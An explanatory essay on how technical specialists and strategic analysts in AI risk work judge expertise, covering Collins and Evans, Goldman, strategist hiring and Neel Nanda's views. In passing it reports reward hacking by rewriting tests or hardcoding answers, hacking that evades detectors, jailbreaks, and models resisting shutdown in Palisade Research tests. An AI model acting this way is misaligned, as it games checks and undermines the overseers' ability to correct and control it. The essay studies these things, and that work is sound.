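# Technical specialists and strategic analysts in AI risk work: who needs to know what

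## What specialists and analysts do, and what it means to know a field

AI risk work is the effort to understand and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems may cause through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The people who do it fall roughly into two groups. Technical specialists build, train, test or study AI systems, or work at research level in a science relevant to the risks, such as biology. Strategic analysts, also called strategists, judge which developments matter for risk and what companies, governments or funders should do about them. A specialist might spend months measuring how often a model cheats on its tests, and an analyst might use the result to advise a regulator. Some people do both jobs, but most do mainly one and take the other group's work partly on trust.

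### Three ways of knowing about reward hacking

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic procedure scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a model can earn a high score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty software, and scores each repair by running tests on the program. The model can earn full marks by fixing the fault, but also by rewriting the tests so that they always pass, or by adding code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

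An analyst has recognition-level knowledge of reward hacking if they know that it happens and see why a model that games its tests might also game a safety check. This is enough to put reward hacking on a list of risks, but it is not much help when a developer announces that hacking has fallen from 2.2% of attempts to 1.6%.

To question that claim, the analyst has to know to ask what the developer counted as a hack, whether people read the transcripts or another model flagged them, and whether the model could have cheated on these tasks at all. The detector's errors also matter more than an outsider might guess. In a made-up example, 200 of 10,000 attempts are hacks, and the detector catches 60% of hacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. It flags 120 hacks and 98 honest attempts, so the developer reports a rate of 2.2%, which is close to the true 2% by luck. If further training halves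 the hacking, the detector flags 60 hacks and 99 honest attempts, and the reported rate drops to 1.6%. But if the training only makes the hacking harder to spot, so that the detector catches 30% of hacks, it flags 60 hacks and 98 honest attempts, and the developer again reports 1.6%.

The headline figure doesn't show which of these two cases applies. An analyst who asks whether anyone rechecked the detector on the new model is asking the right question, even if she could not do the recheck herself. She is using interactional expertise, which means knowing a field's language and reasoning well enough to question its practitioners well. Doing the recheck takes contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work and add to it. A specialist would build tasks with known loopholes, read transcripts by hand to estimate what the detector misses, then change the scoring and see whether the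 hacking stops or moves elsewhere.

### Collins and Evans on expertise

The terms interactional and contributory expertise come from *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002), who based them on their own field. Sociologists usually know nothing about a science when they begin studying it, which Collins and Evans called "no expertise". Those with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse their work. The few who reach contributory expertise could add to the science itself. Recognition-level knowledge would probably still count as no expertise on this scale.

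Collins and Evans applied the scheme to a dispute among the hill farms of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the land. The sheep farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and they had long kept flocks close to a nuclear plant, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans saw the farmers as experts without certificates, and thought the dispute lacked anyone who could combine the two bodies of knowledge. They argued that only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field, but that only the side which has it can take responsibility for combining them. Failing that, a third person who speaks both languages should represent the side that does not. The theory allows the specialist to learn the analyst's language, although people in AI risk work tend to assume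 that the analyst must learn the specialist's.

Collins and Evans also asked what the manager of a large scientific project needs to know, since no manager can contribute to every field involved. They answered that the manager needs "referred expertise", which means having done original work in a related science and so knowing from experience what a contribution involves. An analyst who once did research in a neighbouring field might benefit in the same way. Collins and Evans were much more sceptical of scientists who speak about fields distant from their own, because they thought such scientists' supposed expertise rests mostly on tidied-up accounts of how science works.

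One of their cases shows what goes wrong when people see a result without knowing how to question it. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that this should convince anyone. Other experts noticed that the rails stopped at the point of impact and that the wagon under the flask had no wheels. Rails could have pierced the flask, and wheels could have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. Viewers had no way of knowing that the missing wheels and rails mattered.

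### The gravitational-wave test

Collins tried out the idea of interactional expertise on himself. He had been studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time, since 1972. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he writes that he could talk physics with them over lunch and do a pretty good job of it, though he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He and three co-authors published the research in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006).

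A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins, a sociologist, and another gravitational-wave physicist each answered. Nine other physicists from the field received the seven pairs of answers with the identities disguised, knowing that one of the two respondents was Collins. Seven of the nine could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. A United Press International report of the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same numbers. The blog post *faking versus making* misreports the result, saying that all but one of the judges took the sociologist for the physicist.

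The result is striking, but it comes from one sociologist and nine judges, and the fact that seven judges could not decide is weak evidence that Collins could not be told apart from a physicist. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins and Evans also barred mathematical questions, the most obvious way of exposing him, on the grounds that physicists do no mathematics when they sit in meetings or referee papers. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the magazine's writer that mathematics was central to his work. The judges also assessed only how Collins talked about physics, not whether he could find the mistake in a draft paper or say which of two detectors a funder should pay for. Collins thought that someone in his position could make reasonable technical judgements, as peer reviewers and project managers have to, but the test did not assess this.

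About a decade later he ran a more elaborate version, partly to see how much his knowledge had faded. Nine people answered eight new questions, and markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
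| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The third row is perhaps the most useful for thinking about AI. These scientists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists but did little better than the social scientists, which also partly answers the worry that the questions were easy. The last column is discouraging in a different way, since the markers who knew least gave everyone roughly the same score.

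Collins found his own errors when he marked the others' answers. He thought the physicists had given the wrong reason for putting a detector underground, but he asked around and learned that his own answer had been right ten years earlier and physicists had since changed their minds. He thought a short conversation could fill gaps like this one, but he could not easily regain his sense of the people in the field. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published another paper claiming positive results. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, but physicists had stopped believing Weber and felt no need to read it. Twenty years later, when emails about the first detection began to circulate, Collins knew only 20 of the 45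 correspondents even roughly, and often could not tell how seriously to take what they wrote.

### Choosing whom to believe

Analysts are in that position most of the time, usually with less background than Collins had. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably prefer one of two disagreeing experts when he cannot check their reasons. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts make, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of the two (including credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

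All five have problems. A novice can't assess most of the premises of an expert's argument, so he has to judge how well she argues. If she meets every objection and her rival leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that she knows more, though a polished speaker can fake it. Credentials are a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the candidate has learned what they themselves believe.

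Counting heads is less reliable than it looks, and Goldman gives a proof. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that a first and a second expert believe it. How far their joint agreement should move a novice depends on this ratio:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If the first expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the first bracket is 4, and her agreement raises a novice's odds that a claim is true from even to 4 to 1. A second expert who is just as good and reached his view independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1. But if he would have followed her just as readily had she been wrong, the second bracket is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many more such followers there are. So ten analysts who all cite one laboratory's hacking rate may amount to a single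 piece of evidence.

An outsider can find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer that publishes the hacking rate of a model it sells has a similar reason to prefer a low number.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see who was right. An expert who keeps passing such checks has earned some trust. This works only when novices can see the outcome for themselves in time, and many claims about AI risk concern events that are years away or that people are working to prevent. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*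 is more pessimistic than Goldman and holds that a novice in such cases will not reliably move from doubt to a better justified judgement.

Experts become novices when they leave their own field, and they often fail to notice. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase to mean passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence, or the skill to interpret it. His opening example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then insisted, against the medical research, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Most trespassing is less visible and happens on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field.

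Whether a regulator should block a model that cheats on 2% of its coding tasks is partly a question about detectors and training. It also depends on what harm the cheating would do in use, what the law allows and how rival companies would respond. A specialist who confidently answers the whole question goes beyond their expertise just as much as an analyst who vouches for the 2% figure. One leading AI researcher has publicly warned that his research skill does not carry over to strategy.

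The trespasser's most likely defence is that good thinking works anywhere. Ballantyne responds by citing experiments on learning. Skills carry over between very similar tasks. For example, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. The evidence that skills carry over between less similar tasks is poor, and people misapply what they know. When experimenters told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

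Ballantyne still sees room for people to work outside their own field, since most important questions span several fields. They can look into another field's questions without holding firm opinions on them. They can also make conditional claims. For example, an analyst could say that *if* the detector still works on the new model, the lower hacking rate supports a lighter reporting rule. The best option is to work with someone from the other field who will test their answers. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have a good defence more often than Ballantyne allows, but only if they also know how and to whom to defer. They use "defer" to mean taking the experts' opinions and debates very seriously, which is weaker than the usual sense of adopting a view because of who holds it.

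This leaves people who work on AI risk with three practical questions. How much technical knowledge does an analyst need, if recognising a problem is not enough and nobody can spare thirty years among the specialists? How should specialists and analysts share findings so that each number comes with the conditions attached to it? And how much influence or work does either lose by saying openly where their competence ends?

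## Hiring AI strategists: what employers and advisers have asked for since 2017

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute was one of the first places to hire people to think about AI strategy. Carrick Flynn, who managed its AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for more than a year, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2017 about whom the field needed. He was addressing effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he said most of them could not yet contribute directly, however talented they were.

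Flynn thought the field's questions were too tangled for ordinary research. For example, whether a government should spend more on AI research depends on whether faster progress is good, which depends on who would lead it and how rival countries would respond. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for clarifying ideas and questions in an area whose concepts and methods are not yet defined. He expected this work to produce clearer questions that many more researchers could study, leading to policy recommendations and then to jobs for people who would carry them out.

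Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave as an example the question of how advanced AI might plausibly arrive and how the policy implications of each path differ. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly from roughly its present level to beyond human ability at nearly everything. Garfinkel noted that people who pictured this differently had found it hard even to explain their views to one another. A good list of scenarios would let analysts say, for instance, that a policy helps in two of them and does nothing in a third.

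Flynn thought disentanglement was an aptitude that did not necessarily go with other talents or expertise. He had tried it and failed, and had watched much cleverer people struggle. He admired the philosopher Nick Bostrom's skill at it but had no idea how Bostrom did it. Since Flynn could recognise good work only once someone had finished it, the only useful sign in an applicant was having done it before. This is an awkward way to hire, because it favours people already in the field. A reader can also see that an essay has made a question clearer without knowing whether its answer is right.

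Flynn also listed six kinds of expertise that the field wanted:

- Mandarin, Chinese politics or the Chinese machine-learning community
- international relations
- high-level experience in policy, diplomacy or defence
- forecasting, especially of technology
- quantitative social science
- law or policy

The list omits machine-learning research, and the closest item is knowing the people who do it in China. But Flynn thought strategists could not ignore the technology. In an endnote he quoted the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who compared AI strategy to building a city. In Dafoe's comparison, somebody has to know the price and strength of steel, and the people who study the politics or design the laws have to draw on that knowledge.

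The endnotes also record that some readers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was as important or central as he claimed. Readers disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left for ordinary researchers, and one was unimpressed by his example questions. Flynn's best advice on how to do the work was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He has since marked the post "No longer endorsed", without giving a reason beside the label.

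### Reasoning about institutions from outside

Several commenters found the idea of disentanglement unclear. One asked for three examples, and another suggested that Bostrom design a short essay test to find people who were good at disentanglement.

A commenter who knew the medical establishment from experience raised a more serious objection. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and the commenter suspected that people learn how such organisations work mainly by dealing with them. The commenter thought that if ten smart effective altruists drew up a tidy set of hypotheses about the medical establishment, they would produce nonsense that an insider could expose "in minutes". So the field might need people with high-level working experience of these institutions more than it needed disentanglers. Since such people are hard to find, strategists could meanwhile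 work inside the institutions on less important issues.

The commenter's thought experiment describes what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, though the commenter did not point to an actual mistake by an AI strategist. The problem applies to technical specialists as much as to philosophers. Someone who has trained large models for ten years may not know what a ministry does with a safety report.

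Another commenter, who claimed an inside view of Washington, disagreed with Flynn's view that most policy work should wait. The commenter said that think tanks there were already hiring people to work on AI, and that less careful people would write the policies if careful strategists held back.

### Brundage's advice on technical knowledge

Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, from the same year, gave more practical advice. It set out what people could learn, whereas Flynn had mostly described a talent that they either had or lacked. Brundage worked at the same institute as Flynn and wrote the guide with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The two men commented on each other's drafts, and Flynn recommended the guide to his readers.

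Brundage told strategists to know a fair amount about AI so that they could separate hype from reality and think sensibly about where the field might go. His rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week, and he recommended that people who did not know the vocabulary take an online course first. He told readers to aim for at least what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, by which he meant being able to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference, even if they could not write a research paper.

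Casual conversation is an easier test than the one Collins took. A strategist could pass it and still not think to ask whether anyone had rechecked a reward-hacking detector on a new model.

But Brundage did not expect reading to be enough, so he advised people to take jobs close to technical experts, who could keep their work tied to plausible scenarios. He also warned that the experts disagreed widely, so strategists should follow trends critically for themselves and try to understand the range of plausible outcomes rather than adopt one person's forecast.

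He was particularly excited when AI researchers moved into policy, because few people there had a technical background. They would still need policy expertise, so he suggested that they find a collaborator who had it and that the two learn from each other. For people moving from policy into AI, he recommended online courses, university classes or a master's degree in AI.

In an appendix, Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was more hopeful than Flynn about newcomers. He thought a smart and very self-directed person could plausibly make progress alone, and that 50 to 500 hours was reasonable to spend finding out. 80,000 Hours now warns that the guide is probably out of date.

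### How the requirement changes with the job

When Garfinkel was later asked what people without technical training could do, he said he did not think useful governance work required a strong technical background. Most of the topics on politics and ideal forms of governance in Dafoe's research agenda did not need one, and neither did a long report Garfinkel had co-written on how to distribute the benefits of AI. Many people in the field had trained in the social sciences or humanities.

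He did think that nearly everyone in governance should understand the core concepts of machine learning, though mostly not the mathematics. He gave these examples:

- *Supervised and unsupervised learning*: in the first, a model learns from examples that come with the right answers, and in the second it looks for patterns without them.
- *Stochastic gradient descent*: the usual training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model to reduce its errors on a random sample of the data.
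- *Adversarial examples*: inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model go wrong.

An analyst who knows the third concept can see why a safety filter that works on ordinary requests might fail against a determined attacker. But she couldn't work out from that concept alone how much testing would be enough. Garfinkel accepted that some research and policy work needs deeper knowledge.

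Jamie B, a former machine-learning engineer who was moving into governance, thought an introductory course would teach the wrong things. It is more useful to know how companies train, test and deploy their models, how their engineers think and where they get their news. A few engineer friends can explain this, but a job at an AI company, technical or not, would teach it more thoroughly.

Jamie B did want analysts to learn some technical detail, and gave the example of watermarking, which means tagging a model's output to show that AI produced it. Jamie B thought policymakers should read enough papers to learn what watermarking does and that there was no reliable, tried and tested method, and that they go wrong when they recommend it without knowing which methods exist or how well they work. A few papers seems about right for someone deciding whether to support a watermarking rule, though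 they would need to check whether the methods had become more reliable since. Jamie B admitted to leaving many of these claims unjustified and, as a former engineer, may also underestimate how hard the papers are for other people.

Reading a few papers is not enough preparation for some jobs. *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with American controls on chip exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials had agreed on what they wanted, but the rule did not achieve it because of the chip properties they chose to measure. Testing models for dangerous abilities and setting security standards for AI companies raise similar problems,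 and part of the work is engineering.

For these jobs, 80,000 Hours recommends comfort with numbers, an understanding of how developers build modern systems, the ability to follow machine-learning papers and some programming. Applicants do not need to be at the research frontier, and explaining technical ideas clearly to officials often matters more. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* (2024) had already reported that, according to people who work in Washington, policy employers may eagerly seek someone with only a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. This testimony is useful, but 80,000 Hours tries to steer people into such careers.

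In a small set of interviews in 2023, people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies described similar needs. All of them wanted people who could develop concrete proposals for governments or companies. This requires judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out what a particular official or company would have to do to carry it out. Researchers did not need a scientific degree but did need to be comfortable with probability and statistics. Those working closely with government benefited from enough scientific background to learn quickly about subjects like chip manufacturing.

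The interviews also revealed a shortage of technical researchers who could think strategically. Employers could contract out a well-defined technical question, but not one where part of the job is deciding what the question means, such as how good AI training spread across many locations will become. By 2023, they were therefore looking for people who combined technical expertise with something like Flynn's disentanglement skills.

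### The dispute over training researchers

By 2025 people were arguing about whether the field trained too many researchers. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) describes the field as remarkably successful at finding people and putting them to work. But one critic counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships that year and found only three for people who did not want to do research. Many people who later ran organisations or advised politicians had therefore first won a place for their research ability, which may not have been their main strength.

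Topaz, agucova and Bates estimated in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026) that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, compared with about 300 from programmes for everyone else. They reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or similar generalist often attracts no more than five qualified applicants, even when hundreds apply. They announced a training programme for generalists in the same post, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They also counted some policy fellowships as research and others as non-research, so strategists appear in both groups.

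The arguments that followed were partly about how much a non-researcher needs to know. One commenter thought a really good manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks. Topaz and colleagues had asked for much more background, and one of them replied that it can take months. In a small organisation, a programme manager makes strategic decisions almost every week, and newcomers to AI safety tend to make the wrong ones.

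An experienced hiring manager had made a similar argument in the 2025 debate. They said they would choose a former AI safety researcher over someone with a business degree and years of management, reasoning that the researcher could learn to manage people adequately, but the other candidate could not learn enough of the technical side to set good priorities. The critic who had started the debate replied that this had changed their mind.

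*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* offers a different explanation, in which people with the right skills exist and want to work but nobody matches them to jobs.

Employers publish so little about hiring that these questions are hard to settle. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, collected what she could find from about three years and concluded that there was "close to zero" public information about what governance and policy organisations currently need. Unpublished data suggested demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. The 2023 interviews were still the most comprehensive public source on governance hiring that she had found. In one analysis of job adverts, nearly half of the AI company vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information-security skills, but this is little evidence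 of what employers want from strategists.

There is no evidence about who does the work well. Flynn, Brundage, Garfinkel and the others drew on experience and conversations, and none of them compared the later judgements of strategists with and without technical training. The existing figures measure other things. For example, MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, which shows that they found jobs but not whether they were good at them. Żurek notes that even the best ways of assessing job candidates predict performance only moderately well.

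A fair comparison would require scoring strategists' advice against later events, which may take years to unfold and are often unclear even then. A grantmaker told Żurek that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that longtime political advocates often disagree strongly about which of their own actions helped.

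## A leading researcher's warning about his own strategic views

Employers who hire strategists often value technical experience, partly because they hope it helps people choose the right priorities. Neel Nanda has warned people not to assume that his own technical experience does this for him. He leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, previously worked on a similar team at Anthropic, and had mentored about 50 junior researchers by his mid-twenties.

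### What interpretability researchers do

A trained language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these and the activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes a prompt. But nobody knows what most of these numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out.

For example, researchers may want to know whether a model has detected that a user wants help with a crime. They collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations for each, and fit a simple statistical formula, called a probe, that separates the two groups. They then test the probe on jailbreaks that were not used to fit it. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Nanda's team found that jailbroken models often gave the harmful help but still represented the request as harmful internally,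 so a probe could flag the request.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, puts the probes' accuracy at 99.9%. When Wiblin described them as detecting harmful intentions in an AI, Nanda said listeners would probably be more impressed than they should be. The probes tested for harm in the user's request, which doesn't show what the model intended, and people had had little chance to try to fool the probes.

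### Nanda's argument

In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), Nanda writes that people ask him after his talks whether interpretability will really help make AI safe, and whether it matters if some companies ignore safety. He is happy to try to answer, but thinks people take his answers far too seriously because he is good at research.

In his summary, he calls a research record weak evidence of good strategic judgement, but in the main text he calls it moderate evidence, though far from sufficient. Either description could be right. In a made-up example, one researcher in ten has good strategic judgement, and strong research records are twice as common among those who have it as among those who don't. A strong record then nearly doubles the chance that someone has good judgement, but only to about 18%.

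Nanda's first reason is that the skills differ. Researchers need to write efficient code and try out ideas quickly, which hardly matters in strategy. He felt that many of his own projects had tackled easy problems. He gave more weight to ground-breaking research as evidence of strategic judgment, especially from someone who had done it more than once, and cited Chris Olah's early work on how groups of neurons in a model work together. But even this mainly shows that someone can pursue an ambitious goal, and they might still be poor at judging which goals will matter.

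His second reason is feedback. A programmer often learns within minutes whether their code works, and Nanda can get a clear answer on many of his ideas about models almost as fast. For example, Palisade Research had shown models resisting shutdown while they worked through maths problems. Nanda thought this might be a real sign of self-preservation, while his manager thought it was boring. A colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that they resisted because a shutdown would stop them finishing the problems. The team then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, or that another model would finish the task. The resistance fell to zero, and Nanda accepted that he had been wrong.

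Strategists can't rerun the next ten years with one government policy changed. They have to extrapolate from past trends and draw analogies with things they understand better, and they may not find out whether they were right. Nanda thinks some researchers thrive on constant feedback and do much worse without it, forming a bad view of the big picture and keeping it for years because the evidence is never strong enough to change their minds.

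Nanda's own views on interpretability changed slowly, even though he had research results to learn from, which people predicting the politics of AI mostly lack. When he entered the field, he hoped researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. MATS's profile *Neel Nanda* dates his growing pessimism about this to mid-2024, several years later, and he now expects a partial but useful understanding. Errors in research can also take a long time to fix. One of Nanda's papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he said he was still not entirely sure about the third paper. So the difference in feedback between research and strategy is probably one of degree, though a large one.

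Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he refuses to state publicly his "p(doom)", the probability he gives to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. He also won't say when he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He thinks people anchor on a prominent person's number without asking whether skill at interpretability is relevant to such forecasts. But in the same interview he gave strategic advice. He recommended putting quite a lot of safety work into preparing for AGI to arrive soon and some into projects that produce results after five years or more, and said his exact probabilities would not change this much. Listeners have no better reason to defer to him on this advice than on his forecasts.

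### What strategists need to know

Nanda sets a fairly low technical bar for strategists, below the interactional expertise that Brundage recommended. They need enough knowledge to notice when they are saying something deeply confused, or ready access to experts who can tell them. They don't need to know all the recent papers. But confused people often feel sure of themselves, so a strategist who relies on experts should probably show them drafts routinely, including the ones that seem fine.

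Strategists also need some idea of what a technique could eventually do and where it will fail. Nanda thinks it helps to spend a lot of time on the problem and to know what others in the field believe, though he warns that people's opinions often reflect whom they talk to most. The rest of his list covers subjects on which nobody selects researchers:

- what future AI systems will be able to do, and how they will behave
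- whether a government might run a project to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb
- which companies are likely to get there first, and whether there will be a clear first at all
- how much extra cost companies and governments will accept to make AI safe
- whether the greatest danger comes from loss of control, misuse, accidents or something else

Research papers can make a safety technique look easier to use in a product than it is. Anthropic once altered the internal activations of its Claude model to make a version obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Nanda imagined using the same method to make Google's Gemini more ethical. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change complex, highly optimised software that many other teams depend on, and those teams might resist. A separate program that reads the model's answers would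 meet less resistance. Nanda learned this by trying to get safety techniques into products, and a researcher who had only published papers could easily miss it.

### What readers said in reply

Many readers praised Nanda's candour, but several disagreed with parts of his argument. A commenter who worked in AI policy thought whether the argument held depended on the kind of research. They believed that the quick feedback in interpretability makes strategic thinking harder to learn, and that many social sciences teach it well. They named Francis Fukuyama, James C. Scott and Dominic Cummings as people with clear strategic skill.

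The same commenter listed the traits they associated with the best strategists they knew, and added that these people often borrowed ideas from systems thinking, social evolution and biology. Nanda thought interpretability trained two, perhaps three, of the listed traits, but agreed that thinking about society, politics, power and economics was more relevant.

Social scientists probably know more about how governments behave, but this doesn't show that they learned good judgement from slow feedback. Slow feedback also lets people keep bad ideas. Later in the exchange, the commenter gave Fukuyama's "infamous" prediction of the end of history as one example of a big claim that is hard to judge until events have passed.

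Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made two points in favour of researchers. People who know a field are better at telling who else knows it, which helps them decide whom to trust. Prominent researchers also get information that others don't.

A dispute in October 2026 illustrates his first point. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had seen such neurons as evidence that models pack unrelated concepts together, which would make the models very hard to understand. Cammarata argued that this neuron simply detected a V shape, and that most neurons have one main function.

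Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI, said this might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi quotes an observer who said that half the posts he saw came from excited OpenAI staff outside interpretability, and the other half from interpretability researchers who thought the work was fine.

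Knowing the field helped in comparing the numbers, which came from different models. In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old model. He now estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job in Qwen3-32B, a much newer one. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his new figure for GPT-2 XL as about 70%, from a sample of 500 neurons. Nanda also thought that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and that neurons which look harmless separately might do something dangerous in combination.

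This doesn't settle who is right. Cammarata helped found this line of research, so there are specialists on both sides. Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to understand whole models, which gave him some stake in the answer. Ball was more careful in a longer essay, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he acknowledged that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about what it meant.

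Shlegeris's second point fits Nanda's experience. Nanda had once assumed that the company would probably already be taking any safety measure worth taking. From inside, he saw that this was badly wrong, because people are busy and nobody has the job of looking for such gaps. But prominent people get this sort of access whether or not their judgement is good, and outsiders usually can't check what an insider has heard.

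Another commenter doubted that people were confusing the two skills. They thought questioners saw Nanda as a member of an elite and wanted inside information, contact with important people and the latest thinking. People ask film stars about geopolitics, they pointed out, without believing that acting teaches it. The commenter is probably right about some questioners. But they also admitted going to one of Nanda's sessions thinking that he had come top of his class at Cambridge and that people that clever are right about lots of things, which is very close to the mistake Nanda described. Even someone who asks only out of curiosity might plan a career around the answer.

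A third commenter thought that most people have nobody better to ask than a researcher. Nanda advised learning many people's views well enough to argue for each, then trying to combine them. This takes a lot of time, and Goldman's warning about counting how many people hold a view applies, since researchers who talk to each other every day may not have reached their views independently. People who can't do all this can still hold their opinions less firmly. Another reader pointed out that trusting everyone a bit less may not change whom you listen to, but it should make you less certain.

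### How to tell who is good at strategy

Nanda asked the policy commenter how they knew who was good at strategy. They discussed three kinds of evidence.

Forecasting records are the most objective guide, and the commenter thought them a reasonable one. But as with Goldman's track records, the answers often come too late, and experts forecast poorly that far ahead. Correctly predicting next year's test scores also doesn't show that someone knows what a government should do about them.

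The commenter mostly looked at political influence, such as a senior government post or a role in shaping the Biden administration's AI policy and export controls. Nanda objected that this was a very different skill, and that many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. The commenter replied that they meant influence on policy, and that advisers were a better example than politicians. But influence on policy shows only that somebody listened to the advice. The people who shaped the 2022 chip controls had plenty of influence, and Nvidia still got around them.

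The third kind of evidence is having spotted an important idea years before others did. Nanda called this a special case of a good forecasting record. The commenter agreed, but said the usual scoring of forecasts doesn't capture it. This is hard to judge because people remember the successes and forget how many other ideas the same person backed. Cammarata, for instance, says he helped propose both rival explanations for neurons like the cat-and-car one, so he could claim to have been early whichever turns out to be right.

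Nanda admitted he had no great answer. Besides considering predictions, he gives credit to people whose views on subjects he knows well once seemed wrong or ridiculous to him but later seemed right. He named Shlegeris and Olah as examples. This is a sensible test for Nanda, but it relies on his own judgement of who turned out to be right, and a newcomer can't use it.

Strategic ability may not be a single skill. One commenter argued that experts on strategy for technical safety research would be well behind the experts on company and government strategy. If so, a good record on one type of question is weak evidence of skill on the others. Nanda thought that someone with useful views on AI in general could still say something useful about a new question, though less reliably.

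Researchers can sometimes create feedback where there was none. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team now tests its work on tasks that stand in for important safety problems but can be checked on today's models. In an Anthropic experiment he admires, researchers taught a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Because the researchers knew the answer, they could see which teams succeeded. Most did, and the winning team used an interpretability tool. But nobody can yet check whether the same methods would find a goal that a future model had developed on its own, so a company that relied on them would still be making a strategic judgement.

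## What AI researchers know about risk arguments, and how well experts forecast

Nanda argued, mostly from his own experience, that skill at research doesn't make someone good at strategy. Others have collected data on parts of the question, through a survey of how well AI researchers knew the main ideas in AI safety and several projects in which experts forecast AI's progress and dangers. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

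### Field's survey of AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, or 111 people. He counted people as experts if they had at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were AI safety researchers.

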